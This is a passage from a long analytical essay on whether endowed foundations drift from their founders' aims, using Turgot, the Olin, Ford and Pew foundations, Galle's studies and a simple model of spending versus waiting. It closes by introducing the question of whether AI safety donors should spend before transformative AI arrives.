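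Even a useful foundation, Turgot continued, will decay because founders can't pass on their enthusiasm. A visitor entering a hospital ward for the first time feels horror and pity, but the people who work there every day chat and hand out food without noticing the groans. Inspectors don't solve the problem because somebody would have to inspect them. And a foundation that stayed true to its purpose would still become useless when needs changed. Europe was full of leper hospitals, he wrote, although leprosy had almost disappeared.

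He concluded that governments could redirect old endowments or abolish them, since "ignorant and short-sighted individuals" had no right to bind people not yet born. For most local needs he preferred voluntary associations, whose members could see how their money was used and stop paying if they didn't like it.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill took up the question in 1833 and returned to it in his 1869 essay "Endowments". In writings collected in *Essays on economics and society* (1967), he also held that the state may put old endowments to modern uses, especially education. In November 1833, the Monthly Repository's *An Independent in Church and State* similarly argued that the nation had a right to the best use of the Church of England's property, and proposed spending it on schools, libraries and scientific experiments for everyone.

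Turgot and supporters of drift both think founders can't see far ahead, but they would give a donor opposite advice. If successors improve on founders, as supporters of drift believe, the donor should write a broad charter, endow the foundation permanently and let the trustees change course. Turgot saw change inside an institution mainly as decay, and he saw no reason for a private body to outlive its usefulness. The Ford Foundation's trustees were not elected to improve on Henry Ford's plans, and if present-day opinion ought to guide an old fortune, a legislature or today's donors have a better claim to represent it than a board that picks its own members. Turgot would also have disliked Bradley's safeguards, because they prolong the influence of a donor's opinions after his death.

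Defenders of perpetuity can answer part of this. Unlike a leper hospital, a modern foundation that makes grants can move on to other causes once doctors have cured a disease, and cy-près lets courts change the purposes of narrower foundations. Turgot's fear that foundations would eventually absorb all private property also looks exaggerated. Galle (2016), in *Pay It Forward?*, puts the investments of American foundations and similar bodies at about $1 trillion, roughly 1 percent of American household wealth at the time. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Limits on the Life Spans of Foundation Endowments Make No Sense*, a reply to two scholars who wanted such limits, adds that foundations made only 15 percent of American charitable gifts in 2014. But neither answer addresses the loss of enthusiasm, which could affect a flexible foundation as easily as a rigid one.

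Donors like Olin can agree with Turgot that founders shouldn't try to control their foundations forever, which is a reason to spend the money and close. They don't accept his view that the state should take over, because a donor who wants smaller government will trust officials with his fortune even less than he trusts unknown trustees.

One possible compromise is a foundation with no closing date whose trustees may end it whenever they like. Soskis found that this arrangement was common in the first half of the twentieth century. McGeorge Bundy wrote in his first annual report at Ford that a foundation should regularly ask "if it could do more good dead than alive". The problem for a donor worried about drift is that trustees who have taken the foundation in a direction they prefer have little reason to close it.

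## What survived after the Olin Foundation closed

Closing the Olin Foundation kept strangers from controlling its money, but it also ended the trustees' influence over the people they had funded. After 2005 the grantees had to find other donors. The main legal programs did, and some of them grew. But some of the people and institutions that the foundation supported have since moved away from John Olin's faith in free markets.

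### What the money bought

In 1975, Frank O'Connell, the executive who first ran Olin's free-enterprise program, wrote a 30-page plan that his colleagues called the "Fat Memo". According to Cady's law journal article *The John M. Olin Fellowships and the Advancement of Conservatism* (2016), he proposed judging the foundation by how much it spread the case for capitalism and helped people understand it.

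The foundation spent more on law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to judge legal rules, than on anything else. A court might ask, for example, whether a precaution would have cost less than the likely cost of the accident it could have prevented. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics* dates the first grant to 1974, when the foundation gave $100,000 to a center that Henry Manne, a law professor, ran at the University of Miami. Between 1977 and 2002 the foundation spent more than $68 million on the field, about a sixth of everything it gave away, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*. Chicago, Harvard, Stanford, Virginia and Yale all named law and economics programs after Olin.

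The Olin Foundation gave the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, about $5.5 million over two decades, less than 1.5 percent of its total giving. In April 1982 it helped about 70 students travel to the society's first conference, at Yale. Eugene Meyer, the society's president, has said that without the foundation's support the society "might not exist at all".

Olin also funded think tanks, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Heritage Foundation, and a consortium of conservative student newspapers. It paid for some of the work behind Allan Bloom's *The Closing of the American Mind* and Dinesh D'Souza's *Illiberal Education*, two bestselling attacks on universities. As Miller describes in National Review, it backed both sides of a foreign policy debate. Francis Fukuyama gave his "end of history" lecture at an Olin center in Chicago, and his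 best-known critic, Samuel Huntington, ran an Olin institute at Harvard.

Some of this money probably changed very little. In 2000 the foundation's staff celebrated that 61 former Olin fellows from Yale Law School had become law professors. But Yale based financial aid only on need, and a former fellow wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that Olin's scholarships replaced aid the students would have received anyway. Yale could then spend its own money on something else, much as the Pew trusts could with their restricted funds. James Piereson, who ran the foundation's staff, said of university campuses in general, "I'm not sure we were able to change them much."

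Teles, in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), used the foundation's internal papers to write the standard history of its legal work. He found that people learned by trial and error rather than following a grand strategy. Levine, in *Steve Teles’ The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, draws a lesson for liberals, who had far more money for legal scholarship and advocacy than conservatives did. Conservative donors made many mistakes, but they also practiced what Teles calls "spread-betting", backing several ideas that didn't fit together, including free-market economics, religious conservatism and reading the Constitution by its original intent.

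### The judges who studied economics

The best evidence that any of this changed American law comes from the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two- to three-week course that Manne's center ran from 1976 to 1998. The center paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel, and they could bring their families. Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson both lectured, although George Priest, a regular instructor, thought that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". By 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

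In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) tested whether the course affected judges' decisions. They matched attendance records with about 200,000 federal appeals cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. Judges who attended differed from those who never did even before the course, so the researchers measured how each judge's decisions changed afterward, relative to colleagues on the same court who attended in other years.

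This comparison works only if the year a judge attended had little to do with how the judge's views were changing. There is some reason to believe that. Until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and took them in order of application, so some judges had to wait for a later session. Courts also assign most cases at random, so judges are unlikely to have picked different cases after the course.

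| Outcome | Change in the first years after the course | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions | up about a third of a standard deviation | the effect is near zero when later years are included |
| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | up about 16 percentage points | some judges may already have been moving this way |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | up about 30 percentage points | the sample is small, and the effect falls to 5 points over all years |
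| Convicted defendants sent to prison | up about 6 percentage points | there is no clear effect for drug crimes |

The votes against agencies are probably the most important result, because they show judges deciding cases differently and not just using new words. The effect was about as large when Ash and colleagues included all years. But in several versions of the analysis, judges had begun to turn against the agencies in the three years before they attended, so some may have signed up because their views were already changing. This pattern weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, because it disappears under other reasonable methods.

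Ash and colleagues also estimate that the course could explain a tenth of the rise in conservative voting among appeals judges from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. They multiply a 5-point effect by the 40 percent of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. This is a rough guess because the margin of error around the 5-point effect includes zero. Their claims have become more modest over time. In a draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) reported that for some decisions the training predicted a judge's vote better than party did. In a 2022 draft, they reported that judges became more lenient in antitrust cases, but in the 2024 version they call those results mixed.

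It's also unclear how much credit Olin deserves. Ash and colleagues don't estimate its share of the funding, and Manne had many other donors. In 1980 The Washington Post counted 105 corporate contributors. Manne once raised $110,000 by asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each, slightly more than Olin's $100,000 grant of 1974.

The training could have lasting effects without a permanent funder, whoever paid for it, because federal judges serve for life and later courts follow their rulings. By 2005, appeals judges who had taken the course had written the lead opinion in 28,720 cases, which later appeals courts had cited more than 300,000 times. The course's effect on judges' language faded, but that may be a sign of success. Judges who never attended were also learning from other sources to write about costs and incentives, so those who had taken the course stood out less.

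### Who replaced the money

In 2004, Piereson wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the conservative foundation movement of the 1970s "seems to have run its course". He feared that conservative ideas would quickly lose ground unless new donors appeared. New donors did appear, at least for the legal programs.

After the Olin Foundation closed, its name still appeared in a federal court disclosure, the *Report of Privately Funded Seminars* (2009), among the funders of an April 2007 course for judges, alongside companies such as ExxonMobil and General Motors. From 2008 to 2012, George Mason University, where Manne's center had moved, hosted 45 seminars for judges and Northwestern University hosted 29, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The Koch Foundation and the Searle Freedom Trust, both large conservative funders, sponsored most of these seminars.

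These seminars have continued to reach many judges. Jacobin's *Billionaire-Backed Conservative Legal Groups Are Paying for Judges’ Luxury Vacations* (2023) reports that George Mason and the Federalist Society together funded more than 40 percent of the travel-related payments that federal judges reported in 2021 and 2022. UKMC (2019), a group that campaigns against Koch money in universities, says that George Mason's center has taught more than 5,000 judges. That figure must include many state judges, because the federal district and appeals courts have fewer than 900 judges.

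But a typical course is now much shorter. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus* describes 21 hours of lectures over several days, compared with at least two weeks under Manne. The results for the old courses therefore don't show that the new ones change how judges vote.

The center has also found new kinds of donors. The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025) reports that large technology companies have funded the George Mason organization behind its antitrust seminars. This is largely consistent with the original program, since Manne had also used antitrust to persuade companies to give. The center now asks judges to include it in their wills as well (Law & Economics Center, *The Judicial Education Legacy Circle*).

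A program to help young conservatives become law professors survived the Olin Foundation's closure but shrank. Piereson and Meyer created it in 1996 because liberal professors controlled most existing fellowships. Fellows got a year at a good law school to write the articles they needed to get a teaching job. When Olin closed, it left the Federalist Society $1.2 million, which mainly covers the program's administration. Searle took over most of the cost of the fellowships, with help from the Thomas W. Smith Foundation, and the program is now named after all three foundations.

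Of the 48 fellows from 1997 to 2011 who hadn't gone to teach abroad, Cady found that 32 had won permanent or tenure-track jobs at American law schools. Only 12 percent of all applicants for such jobs succeeded between 1991 and 2007. But the fellows were exceptional candidates to begin with. Two thirds had degrees from just five law schools, and a dozen had clerked at the Supreme Court, including Amy Coney Barrett, who later became a justice. Several fellows told Cady that the fellowship year had helped them a great deal, and one said he wouldn't have become a professor without it.

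Of the 30 fellows who started before 2007, 23 found teaching jobs, compared with nine of the next 17. Law schools were hiring fewer people after the 2008 recession, and some fellows lost interest in teaching. The program had averaged more than three fellows a year but had cut back to one or two by the time Cady wrote. Most of the fellows who became professors did not use their classes to promote conservative ideas, and some hid their views until they had tenure.

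Law and economics needed a conservative patron less because universities had accepted it as ordinary scholarship. Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (December 2008) reported that the Kauffman Foundation, which supports entrepreneurship, was putting $10 million into law school research and had taken Manne as its model. The University of Chicago opened an institute with its own training program for judges. Stanford's Olin program, which began in 1987, was still offering research grants for 2025–26.

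### Drift among the grantees

Once law and economics belonged to the universities, donors had little say over its politics. Piereson had chosen the field partly because deans would accept it easily. He said a dean would reject a program in conservative constitutional law but would see law and economics as "a program with academic content". Because the field was academic, professors at the elite schools could also hire whoever they thought did the best work. Teles found that as the field became mainstream, moderate liberals came to dominate it, and it became more mathematical and harder for other law professors to follow.

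Olin's money also went to George Mason, where Manne became dean and built an openly libertarian law school. Farrell (2009), writing on the blog Crooked Timber, contrasts it with the programs at elite universities. George Mason has kept much more of the libertarian outlook than those programs have. As with the Bradley Foundation, choosing people who shared the donor's beliefs seems to have protected those beliefs better than funding a subject the donor hoped would lead people toward them.

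The elite programs still did some of what Olin wanted. The former Yale fellow, who now teaches at George Mason, observes that a speaker who mentions "exploited workers" at a law school will probably have to define the phrase, while historians would accept it without a definition. That is a success by O'Connell's test of spreading and explaining market ideas, but less of one if Olin expected those ideas to make professors conservative.

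Individual fellows have also gone in different directions, and Olin probably would not have paid for the work of both Ilya Somin and Adrian Vermeule. Somin, a fellow in 2002, helped bring one of the lawsuits against President Trump's tariffs that reached the Supreme Court, which ruled against the tariffs in February 2026. Vermeule, a fellow in 1997, now teaches at Harvard and argues for a powerful state that promotes the common good.

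The same disagreement now divides the whole conservative movement. In 1977 Olin told The New York Times that his greatest ambition was "to see free enterprise re-established in this country", and most conservative leaders of the next few decades would have agreed. Since Trump won the Republican nomination in 2016, many conservative leaders have come to support tariffs and a more active government. The Heritage Foundation's 2023 policy handbook for the next Republican president included one essay supporting free trade and another supporting tariffs in its chapter on trade.

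Heritage has since had a more public crisis. In October 2025 its president, Kevin Roberts, defended the broadcaster Tucker Carlson after Carlson's friendly interview with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. Several board members and employees resigned, and in December more than a dozen staff members left for a group founded by Mike Pence, Trump's first vice president and a supporter of free trade.

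The immediate dispute was about antisemitism, so the departures alone don't prove that Heritage has given up on markets. But two opinion pieces see a larger change. *The Ghost of Paul Weyrich in the Halls of Heritage* (Ruse, 2026) attributes the departures to a deeper ideological shift. *Kevin Roberts’s one-sided ‘fusion’ is a NatCon power play* (Harsanyi, 2026) argues that the alliance Roberts now proposes offers little to classical liberals, who want free markets and limited government. Roberts was still president in November 2026, when NPR interviewed him for *President of The Heritage Foundation looks ahead to the future* (Larson, Schmitz and Robbins, 2026). After a bad midterm election for conservatives that month, he said in a Heritage statement carried by Newsroom America that its mission hadn't changed.

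Paul Weyrich, one of Heritage's founders, cared more about religion and culture than Olin did, so some people at Heritage may see the recent changes as a return to its original priorities. Olin's grants paid for work he agreed with at the time, but they didn't entitle him to decide what positions Heritage would take 20 years later.

If the Olin Foundation had stayed open, it could have stopped funding Heritage and instead funded the people who left it. But by 2025 few, if any, of its trustees would have known Olin. They would probably have come from the same movement, and might have changed their minds along with it. By closing the foundation, the original trustees prevented Olin's fortune from ever funding a campaign for tariffs, but also gave up the chance to fund one against them.

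### How much the closing date mattered

Two of the Olin Foundation's most celebrated grants, to Manne in 1974 and to the Federalist Society's first conference in 1982, came before the foundation began spending heavily in the second half of the 1980s. A perpetual foundation could have afforded both, though Olin's admirers often present its achievements as an argument for closing.

Those grants mattered partly because they came early. A few thousand dollars can determine whether a student group holds its first conference, but would make no difference to the Federalist Society now. In the judges study, the course also had a larger effect early on. It changed judges' language by about half a standard deviation before 1987, when law and economics was still new to most of them, compared with a third over the whole period. A planned closing date may push trustees to give early, but they can also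 do so without one.

The foundation was also lucky in its timing. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a review of Teles's book, connects the rise of the conservative legal movement to the decline of the New Deal political order and to Ronald Reagan's presidency. Gindis and Medema, in *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines*, add that law schools already wanted to teach more social science, and that a rival movement based on sociology had failed to establish itself. Manne offered economics to people who already wanted something like it. Reagan's election also meant that judges who had learned to distrust regulation would hear more cases alongside colleagues who agreed with them.

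Money still mattered in that climate. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, thinks Teles's most important finding is that legal change requires not only public demand but also trained lawyers, organizations to employ them and judges willing to listen. Olin helped supply all of these, but so did other funders. The Liberty Fund also paid for Manne's work, and Piereson himself credited the Scaife, Bradley and Walton foundations.

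The closing date let the foundation give about $20 million a year. Philanthropy Roundtable estimates that a perpetual foundation of its size would have given about a third of that, or $6.7 million. The foundation spent an average of about $2.7 million a year on law and economics and less than $300,000 a year on the Federalist Society. A perpetual Olin Foundation could have paid for both with less than half its budget, but it would have had much less for think tanks, magazines, books and student newspapers.

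If Teles is right about spread-betting, that extra breadth was valuable, because nobody knew in 1985 which grants would succeed. But a perpetual foundation could probably have afforded the two programs with the strongest claim to have changed American law.

The closing also worked as well as it did because other conservative funders stayed open. Searle and Koch could take over the judges' seminars in part because they still had money in 2005, and Bradley has no closing date. Searle, however, was due to spend its money by 2025, so the law fellowships need a new main donor for the second time in 20 years. A donor who plans to close can leave the next round of funding to others only if some of them will still be open.

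## How often foundations drift, and what waiting costs

The Ford and Pew cases show that a foundation can drift, and the Bradley case shows that a board can preserve a founder's politics for 60 years. These cases don't show how often foundations drift, because writers chose them for their outcomes.

Critics' examples of drift don't show how often foundations drift. Suppose the United States had 1,000 large foundations in 1960, and critics have since written about 20 that changed sides. If the other 980 stayed loyal, 2 percent have drifted. If another 600 changed sides without anyone writing about it, 62 percent have. Joel Fleishman's list of foundations that followed their donors' wishes doesn't show the rate either, because he picked them for their loyalty.

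The choice of cases is skewed in other ways too. Critics look hardest for the kind of drift they dislike, and they need a donor whose opinions were recorded. Samples of very old charities are biased in the opposite direction, because they include only the charities that survived.

Even a fair count would have to include how long the drift took. If a fifth of foundations drift within 50 years, the annual rate is about 0.45 percent; if half do, it is about 1.4 percent.

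### What changes when the last donor dies

In *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (2021), Galle avoided much of this problem by studying thousands of foundations not chosen for their politics. He wanted to measure agency costs, economists' term for the gap between what people want and what those acting for them do.

Galle's main source was the Foundation Directory, a reference work published about every three years since the early 1960s. It covers the larger foundations, which hold more than 80 percent of all foundation assets, and lists each one's donors and whether they are still alive. After excluding corporate and community foundations, he had about 29,000 yearly records from some 6,200 foundations, from 1960 to 1992, plus the 1998 edition. He also used tax data on every private foundation from 1987 to 2012, which has more financial detail but doesn't show whether the donors are living.

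Galle followed each foundation over time and looked at what changed when its last living donor died. Comparing foundations with and without a living donor would prove little, because those without one tend to be older and larger. The date of a death is largely chance, and a foundation's size, staff and mission usually change slowly, so a sudden change when the last donor dies is probably related to that loss.

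He found that the death of the last donor raised a foundation's overhead ratio, the share of its spending that goes to salaries and administration, by about 12 percent. The average ratio was 16.5 percent, so this is an increase of about 2 percentage points. A foundation spending $10 million a year would spend roughly $200,000 more on overhead. The margin of error for the 12 percent estimate runs from about 4 to 21 percent. Administrative spending also rose, by about 14 percent, so the ratio didn't go up merely because grants went down.

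The payout rate fell by about 7 percent (the range of error is about 2 to 12 percent), or 0.6 points from an average of 9.1 percent of assets. Payout was highest in the few years before the donor's death and kept falling for years afterward, to about the legal minimum of 5 percent. Galle thinks managers caused this longer decline by protecting their jobs, but he accepts that he can't prove it.

As a check, he looked at foundations that went from two living donors to one, and found no clear change in overhead or payout. In a smaller sample with better financial data, overhead rose more, by about 23 percent, but the fall in payout was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

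Overhead may also rise because donors do unpaid work that the foundation has to pay for once they die. But then losing one of two donors should also raise costs, and Galle found the same jump in foundations that already paid their officers. Or donors may want their heirs to draw salaries from the foundation. Galle can't rule this out, though he found in earlier research that overhead fell by 5 to 10 percent when states gave donors the right to sue.

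The payout result is weaker, mainly because of bequests. Many donors leave their foundation more money when they die. If the foundation's assets double and its grants grow more slowly, its payout rate falls even if nobody's attitude to spending changes. This happened at the Olin Foundation when the second half of Olin's estate arrived. Galle considers a related idea, that living donors spend freely because they can always add to the fund. He replies that spending rises as donors near death, when they have little time left to earn more. But a donor near death may also spend freely because the foundation will soon receive a bequest.

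Galle's study measures costs and behavior, not ideology. A foundation can double its office costs and still fund exactly what its donor wanted, or change its politics without hiring anyone. Staying loyal to the donor can itself raise costs, since someone has to vet new trustees and check each grant against the donor's views. A donor who hoped the foundation would last may also have wanted a lower payout rate.

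Galle calls overhead and payout "the tip of the agency iceberg". He argues that donors can check costs more easily than the choice of causes, so managers probably depart from donors' wishes even more in what they fund. That is plausible, but his data can't test it. Managers who want a comfortable job may still share the donor's politics. Changes in overhead and in causes may also happen at different times. Overhead jumped by the first edition of the directory after the donor's death, while Pew was still funding conservative groups ten years after J. Howard Pew died.

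### Guesses at a yearly drift rate

Writers on patient philanthropy have tried hardest to estimate the rate of drift. Patient philanthropy is the idea that donors should invest their money for decades or even centuries and give it away later. These writers need a drift rate because a small yearly risk becomes a large one over that time. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money.

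| Rate per year | What it rests on | Still loyal after 25 years | Still loyal after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | a quick look at long-lived institutions | 88 percent | 78 percent |
| 2 percent | a personal estimate for a committed donor with a well-designed fund | 60 percent | 36 percent |
| 4 percent | how often American nonprofits close | 36 percent | 13 percent |
| 10 percent | small samples of individual effective altruists | 7 percent | under 1 percent |

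Neither of the two highest figures measures drift in foundations. The 10 percent rate describes individuals who lost interest or stopped giving, which a person can do far more easily than a foundation with a charter and a board. The 4 percent rate describes nonprofits, most of which must keep raising funds to survive. An endowed foundation doesn't have to, so the rate is an upper limit on its risk of losing the money altogether.

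The lowest figure comes from the economist Philip Trammell, in the podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). He took what he called "a cursory look" at institutions founded over the past thousand years, mostly in the last few hundred. He counted only those that meant to last and had fairly well-defined values, and he thought they typically kept to those values for about 200 years. Medieval religious orders, for example, began with vows of poverty, but some had palaces 200 years later. His figure includes both drift and the seizure of assets by governments or conquerors.

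Trammell called the figure very tentative, and he had no statistics on drift itself. He pointed out that founders' values are often unclear. For example, nobody can be sure whether the founders of ScotsCare, a centuries-old charity for poor Scots in London, cared about Scots in particular or just saw an urgent problem of their day. He also excluded family trusts, which he said "tend to have done quite badly", because he had large, professional funds in mind that wouldn't resemble them. For a donor setting up a family-run foundation, 0.5 percent is probably too low.

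Other writers have noted that nations also cease to exist at a rate of about 0.5 percent a year. But that rate only measures survival, and an institution can survive while changing nearly everything it stands for. The Catholic Church, for example, holds very different positions today on many questions than it did in the eleventh century.

Gwern argues in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* that permanent charities have a much worse historical record than Trammell believes. Founders of temples, monasteries and Islamic charitable endowments almost always meant them to last forever, and nearly all of them are gone. Trammell answers that these failures weren't independent, because one conquest can destroy thousands of endowments at once. If the risk of such a conquest is 0.5 percent a year, any one endowment has only a 0.7 percent chance of lasting a thousand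 years, so thousands of failures with no survivors would be compatible with a low yearly risk.

Gwern replies that the endowments had separate managers, money and tasks, so the share that failed is still a fair measure of how durable they were. Both have a point, because failures that happen together make an estimate less certain but don't make it too high. The historical record is consistent with a rate as low as 0.5 percent but provides little evidence for it.

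The same caution applies to American foundations. Ford and Pew both moved left between the 1950s and the 1990s, but much of the educated class they hired from was moving the same way, so the two cases may be closer to one piece of evidence than two.

*Investing to give report*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, treats drift as a smaller risk. It estimates that investing for ten years and then giving does more good than giving now in 70 percent of cases. Financial returns affect that result most, and the risk of losing the money or its purpose affects it least. That is reasonable over ten years, since even a 2 percent annual drift rate leaves an 82 percent chance that the fund stays true to its purpose. But Founders Pledge also expects good legal design to remove most of the risk, for example by requiring the fund to give its money to charity. That requirement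 would prevent personal use of the money, but it wouldn't have prevented the drift in J. Howard Pew's case, where all the money went to charity.

### A simple model of waiting

A drift rate becomes useful once a donor can compare it with what the money earns by waiting. The following model is an original illustration, and none of the writers above proposed it. It has four yearly rates:

- r is what the fund earns after inflation.
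- p is the payout rate.
- h is the drift rate.
- d is how fast a grant loses its power to advance the donor's aims, perhaps because the best opportunities pass.

A fund that starts with one dollar and pays out p each year has e^((r − p)t) dollars left after t years, so it is then spending p × e^((r − p)t) a year. The chance that it is still loyal is e^(−ht), and each dollar it spends does e^(−dt) as much good as a dollar today. Multiplying these together and adding up all future years gives

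expected useful spending = p / (p − r + h + d)

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. (If it isn't, the total grows without limit, which means the rates can't stay the same forever.) Spending the whole dollar today scores exactly 1. The fund beats that only if p is larger than p − r + h + d, which is the same as saying that r is larger than h + d. Waiting therefore wins only when the money grows faster than drift and lost opportunities eat away at its value. The payout rate changes how much waiting gains or loses, but not which side wins.

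If a perpetual foundation earns 5 percent and pays out 5 percent, and h + d is 3 percent, each dollar of its endowment does as much good as $1.67 spent today, though the foundation needs about 31 years to catch up with a donor who spent the same amount at once. If h + d is 7 percent, each dollar does as much good as 71 cents spent today.

The model treats money that has drifted as worthless, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose h is 1 percent and d is 2 percent. If all the foundation's future spending counted in full, it would be worth as much as $2.50 spent today, with $1.67 coming before the foundation drifts and 83 cents after. The model counts only the $1.67. If the later trustees' grants are still half as useful to the donor, the total is about $2.08. If they help his opponents as much as the earlier grants helped him, they reduce the $1.67 to about 83 cents. That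 is less than the dollar he could spend today, so a donor like John Olin should spend now, while a donor to hospitals facing the same drift rate should wait.

Uncertainty about h has a similar effect. Suppose a donor thinks the drift rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 10 percent, with d at 2 percent. The two possible scores are 2.00 and 0.42, which average 1.21, so waiting is better even though the average of h + d, 7.25 percent, seems to favor spending now. The chance of a very loyal foundation counts for more because such a foundation would do good for so long. This result holds only if drifted money is merely wasted. If it helps the other side, the average score falls slightly below zero.

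The drift rate also probably changes over time. It may be 0.5 percent while the donor's friends run the board and 4 percent once strangers do. With r at 5 percent and d at 2 percent, each year of waiting gains 2.5 percent with the friends in charge and loses 1 percent with the strangers. In that case, the donor should have the friends spend the money before they retire, much as Olin did.

### What a foundation earns, and what it loses by waiting

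Five percent is a reasonable guess for r, though perhaps slightly generous. The 115 foundations in Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns* (2026) had a median return above 10 percent in 2025, for the third year in a row, but that is before inflation and during a boom. The Brinson Foundation aims for 4 to 4.5 percent after inflation over the long term and expects even that to be difficult. American stocks have averaged more than 7 percent after inflation over the past century, but investors in Russia or China in 1900 eventually lost everything, and an average for the world is nearer 5 percent.

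Trustees can also invest badly. Gwern cites the estate of Wellington R. Burt, which shrank from about $400 million in today's money to about $100 million over almost a century. It suffered no scandal or seizure, and it shrank while the American economy grew enormously.

Five percent is also a realistic payout rate, because most private foundations tie their spending to the legal minimum, according to Cambridge Associates (2025).

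The hardest number to estimate is d, and much of the argument about payout rates is about it. In 2003 a group that included McKinsey consultants argued that a dollar given to charity today is worth considerably more than one given later, just as investors value a dollar now above a dollar next year. Klausner disputed whether that reasoning applies to foundations in *When Time Isn't Money* (2003). Investors prefer money now partly out of impatience, but a foundation has no obvious reason to care less about a child who will be hungry in 2050 than about one who is hungry today. He argued that a donor should count only real changes in what a grant can achieve.

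Grants can also earn a return. Proscio, in *Value, Time, and Time-Limited Philanthropy*, quotes an investment adviser to Atlantic Philanthropies, who said a foundation should give sooner if the social return on its grants "compounds at a higher rate than your financial assets would". The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Rethinking Payout* argues that the social return almost certainly does compound faster, because the usual models leave out benefits such as stability and dignity. But a benefit can be large without compounding. A scholarship may raise a student's income for 40 years, but the student will spend most of that income instead of funding more scholarships. A grant can outgrow an investment over decades only if its effects keep producing further effects, as they may when it trains people who go on to train others.

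Even then, Trammell warns that a donor should count only what wouldn't have happened anyway. The people a movement recruits most easily were often already inclined to do something similar.

Learning can make d smaller or even negative. A donor in 1820 couldn't have known that bed nets prevent malaria, so a fund that waited two centuries could have done far more about the disease. In *Pay It Forward?*, Galle points out that waiting also limits learning, because foundations learn from their own successes and failures, and have fewer of both when they make fewer grants. He adds that foundations' wealth is growing quickly, so delaying a grant moves money from a time when it is scarce to a time when it will be plentiful.

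For ideological donors, d depends on how long the argument they care about stays open. Olin expected his to be settled within a generation or so, which implies a high d. People who expect transformative AI soon may put d higher still, and have built their own models to account for this. Olin's foundation earned about 8 percent a year after inflation from the end of 1993 to late 2001, so by the simple rule, waiting would have been better in those years unless h + d was above 8 percent. Few of the drift rates in the table are above 8 percent on their own.

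### When fast spending wastes money

The model also assumes that the last dollar spent this year does as much good as the first, which is rarely true. A foundation that gives away $1 billion in a year will fund its best applicants and then many worse ones.

This changes the answer a lot when r and h + d are close together. With r at 5 percent and h + d at 7 percent, a dollar loses about 2 percent of its expected value if the donor holds it for one year, 18 percent over ten years and 63 percent over 50. If the last dollar spent this year would do a third less good than the first dollar spent in some later year, holding it is worthwhile for ten years but not for 50. A donor who thinks waiting loses value should therefore still spread the money over some years, but usually not over generations.

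The economist Frank Ramsey's 1928 model of saving gives a more exact answer. Suppose each doubling of a year's grants adds the same amount of good, and d reduces the good done in each later year by the same proportion, however much the foundation spends. The best payout rate is then h + d, whatever the fund earns. A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, but it also gives the foundation more money later, so an extra dollar does less good then. In this version, the two effects cancel out.

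A donor who estimates h + d at 7 percent should then pay out 7 percent a year and let the fund shrink slowly. A donor who estimates it at 3 percent would want to pay out 3 percent, but American law doesn't let a private foundation do that for long. On this model, the Olin Foundation's payout rate of roughly 20 percent was right only if h + d was also about 20 percent, its grants lost little of their effect as they grew, or its trustees badly wanted to keep the money from strangers.

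A donor also has to consider what others are spending. If a field already receives $500 million a year, a foundation with $5 million will hardly change the effect of an additional dollar, so it can follow the simple rule and either spend everything or wait. If a field receives almost nothing now but richer donors are likely to arrive in ten years, the first few million dollars should be spent early. Law and economics was in roughly this position when Olin's trustees first funded it in 1974.

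### How to measure ideological drift

Most of the data for a better estimate of h already exists. Researchers could draw 200 foundations at random, including those that have since closed, from early editions of the Foundation Directory, so that nobody chooses a foundation because of how it turned out. They would describe each donor's aims using only wills, letters, speeches and grants from the donor's lifetime. The people doing this shouldn't know what the foundation funded later, or they may find hints of the later grants in the earlier letters.

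Private foundations' tax returns are public and list their grants, so other researchers could rate the recipients. Two teams with opposing politics could rate the same groups separately and publish their disagreements, to avoid the doubts about Lerner and Nagai's study of Pew. They would also need to agree in advance on what counts as drift, such as five straight years of giving more to groups that oppose the donor's aims than to groups that share them.

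Like Galle, researchers could compare each foundation before and after its last donor died. They would need a comparison group of foundations whose donors were still alive in the same years, because donors and the organizations they fund also change their views. With enough cases, they could test whether narrow charters, family seats or committed staff affect drift.

A study of 200 foundations would be enough to narrow the range considerably. Over 40 years, an annual drift rate of 0.5 percent would produce about 36 cases and a rate of 2 percent about 110, a difference too large to be explained by chance if foundations drift independently. If they tend to drift together, the study would have to cover several periods, and preferably several countries.

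The hardest problem would be donors like Edsel Ford, who left little record of what he wanted. Researchers would have to leave many of them out. The resulting rate of drift would mainly reflect foundations whose donors wrote their views down and probably chose their trustees more carefully, so the rate for other foundations could well be higher.

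## Spend before transformative AI, or save for it

A donor who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has little reason to worry about what trustees will believe in fifty years, so the drift rate matters much less than d, the rate at which a grant loses its power to advance the donor's aims. In 2026 the largest funder of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, set out to nearly triple its giving, partly because it thought time was short. By contrast, William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, argued that large donors should save most of their money until AI is far more powerful.

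Both take seriously the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, is only a few years away. They disagree about how useful money will be once it arrives.

### How much funders are spending

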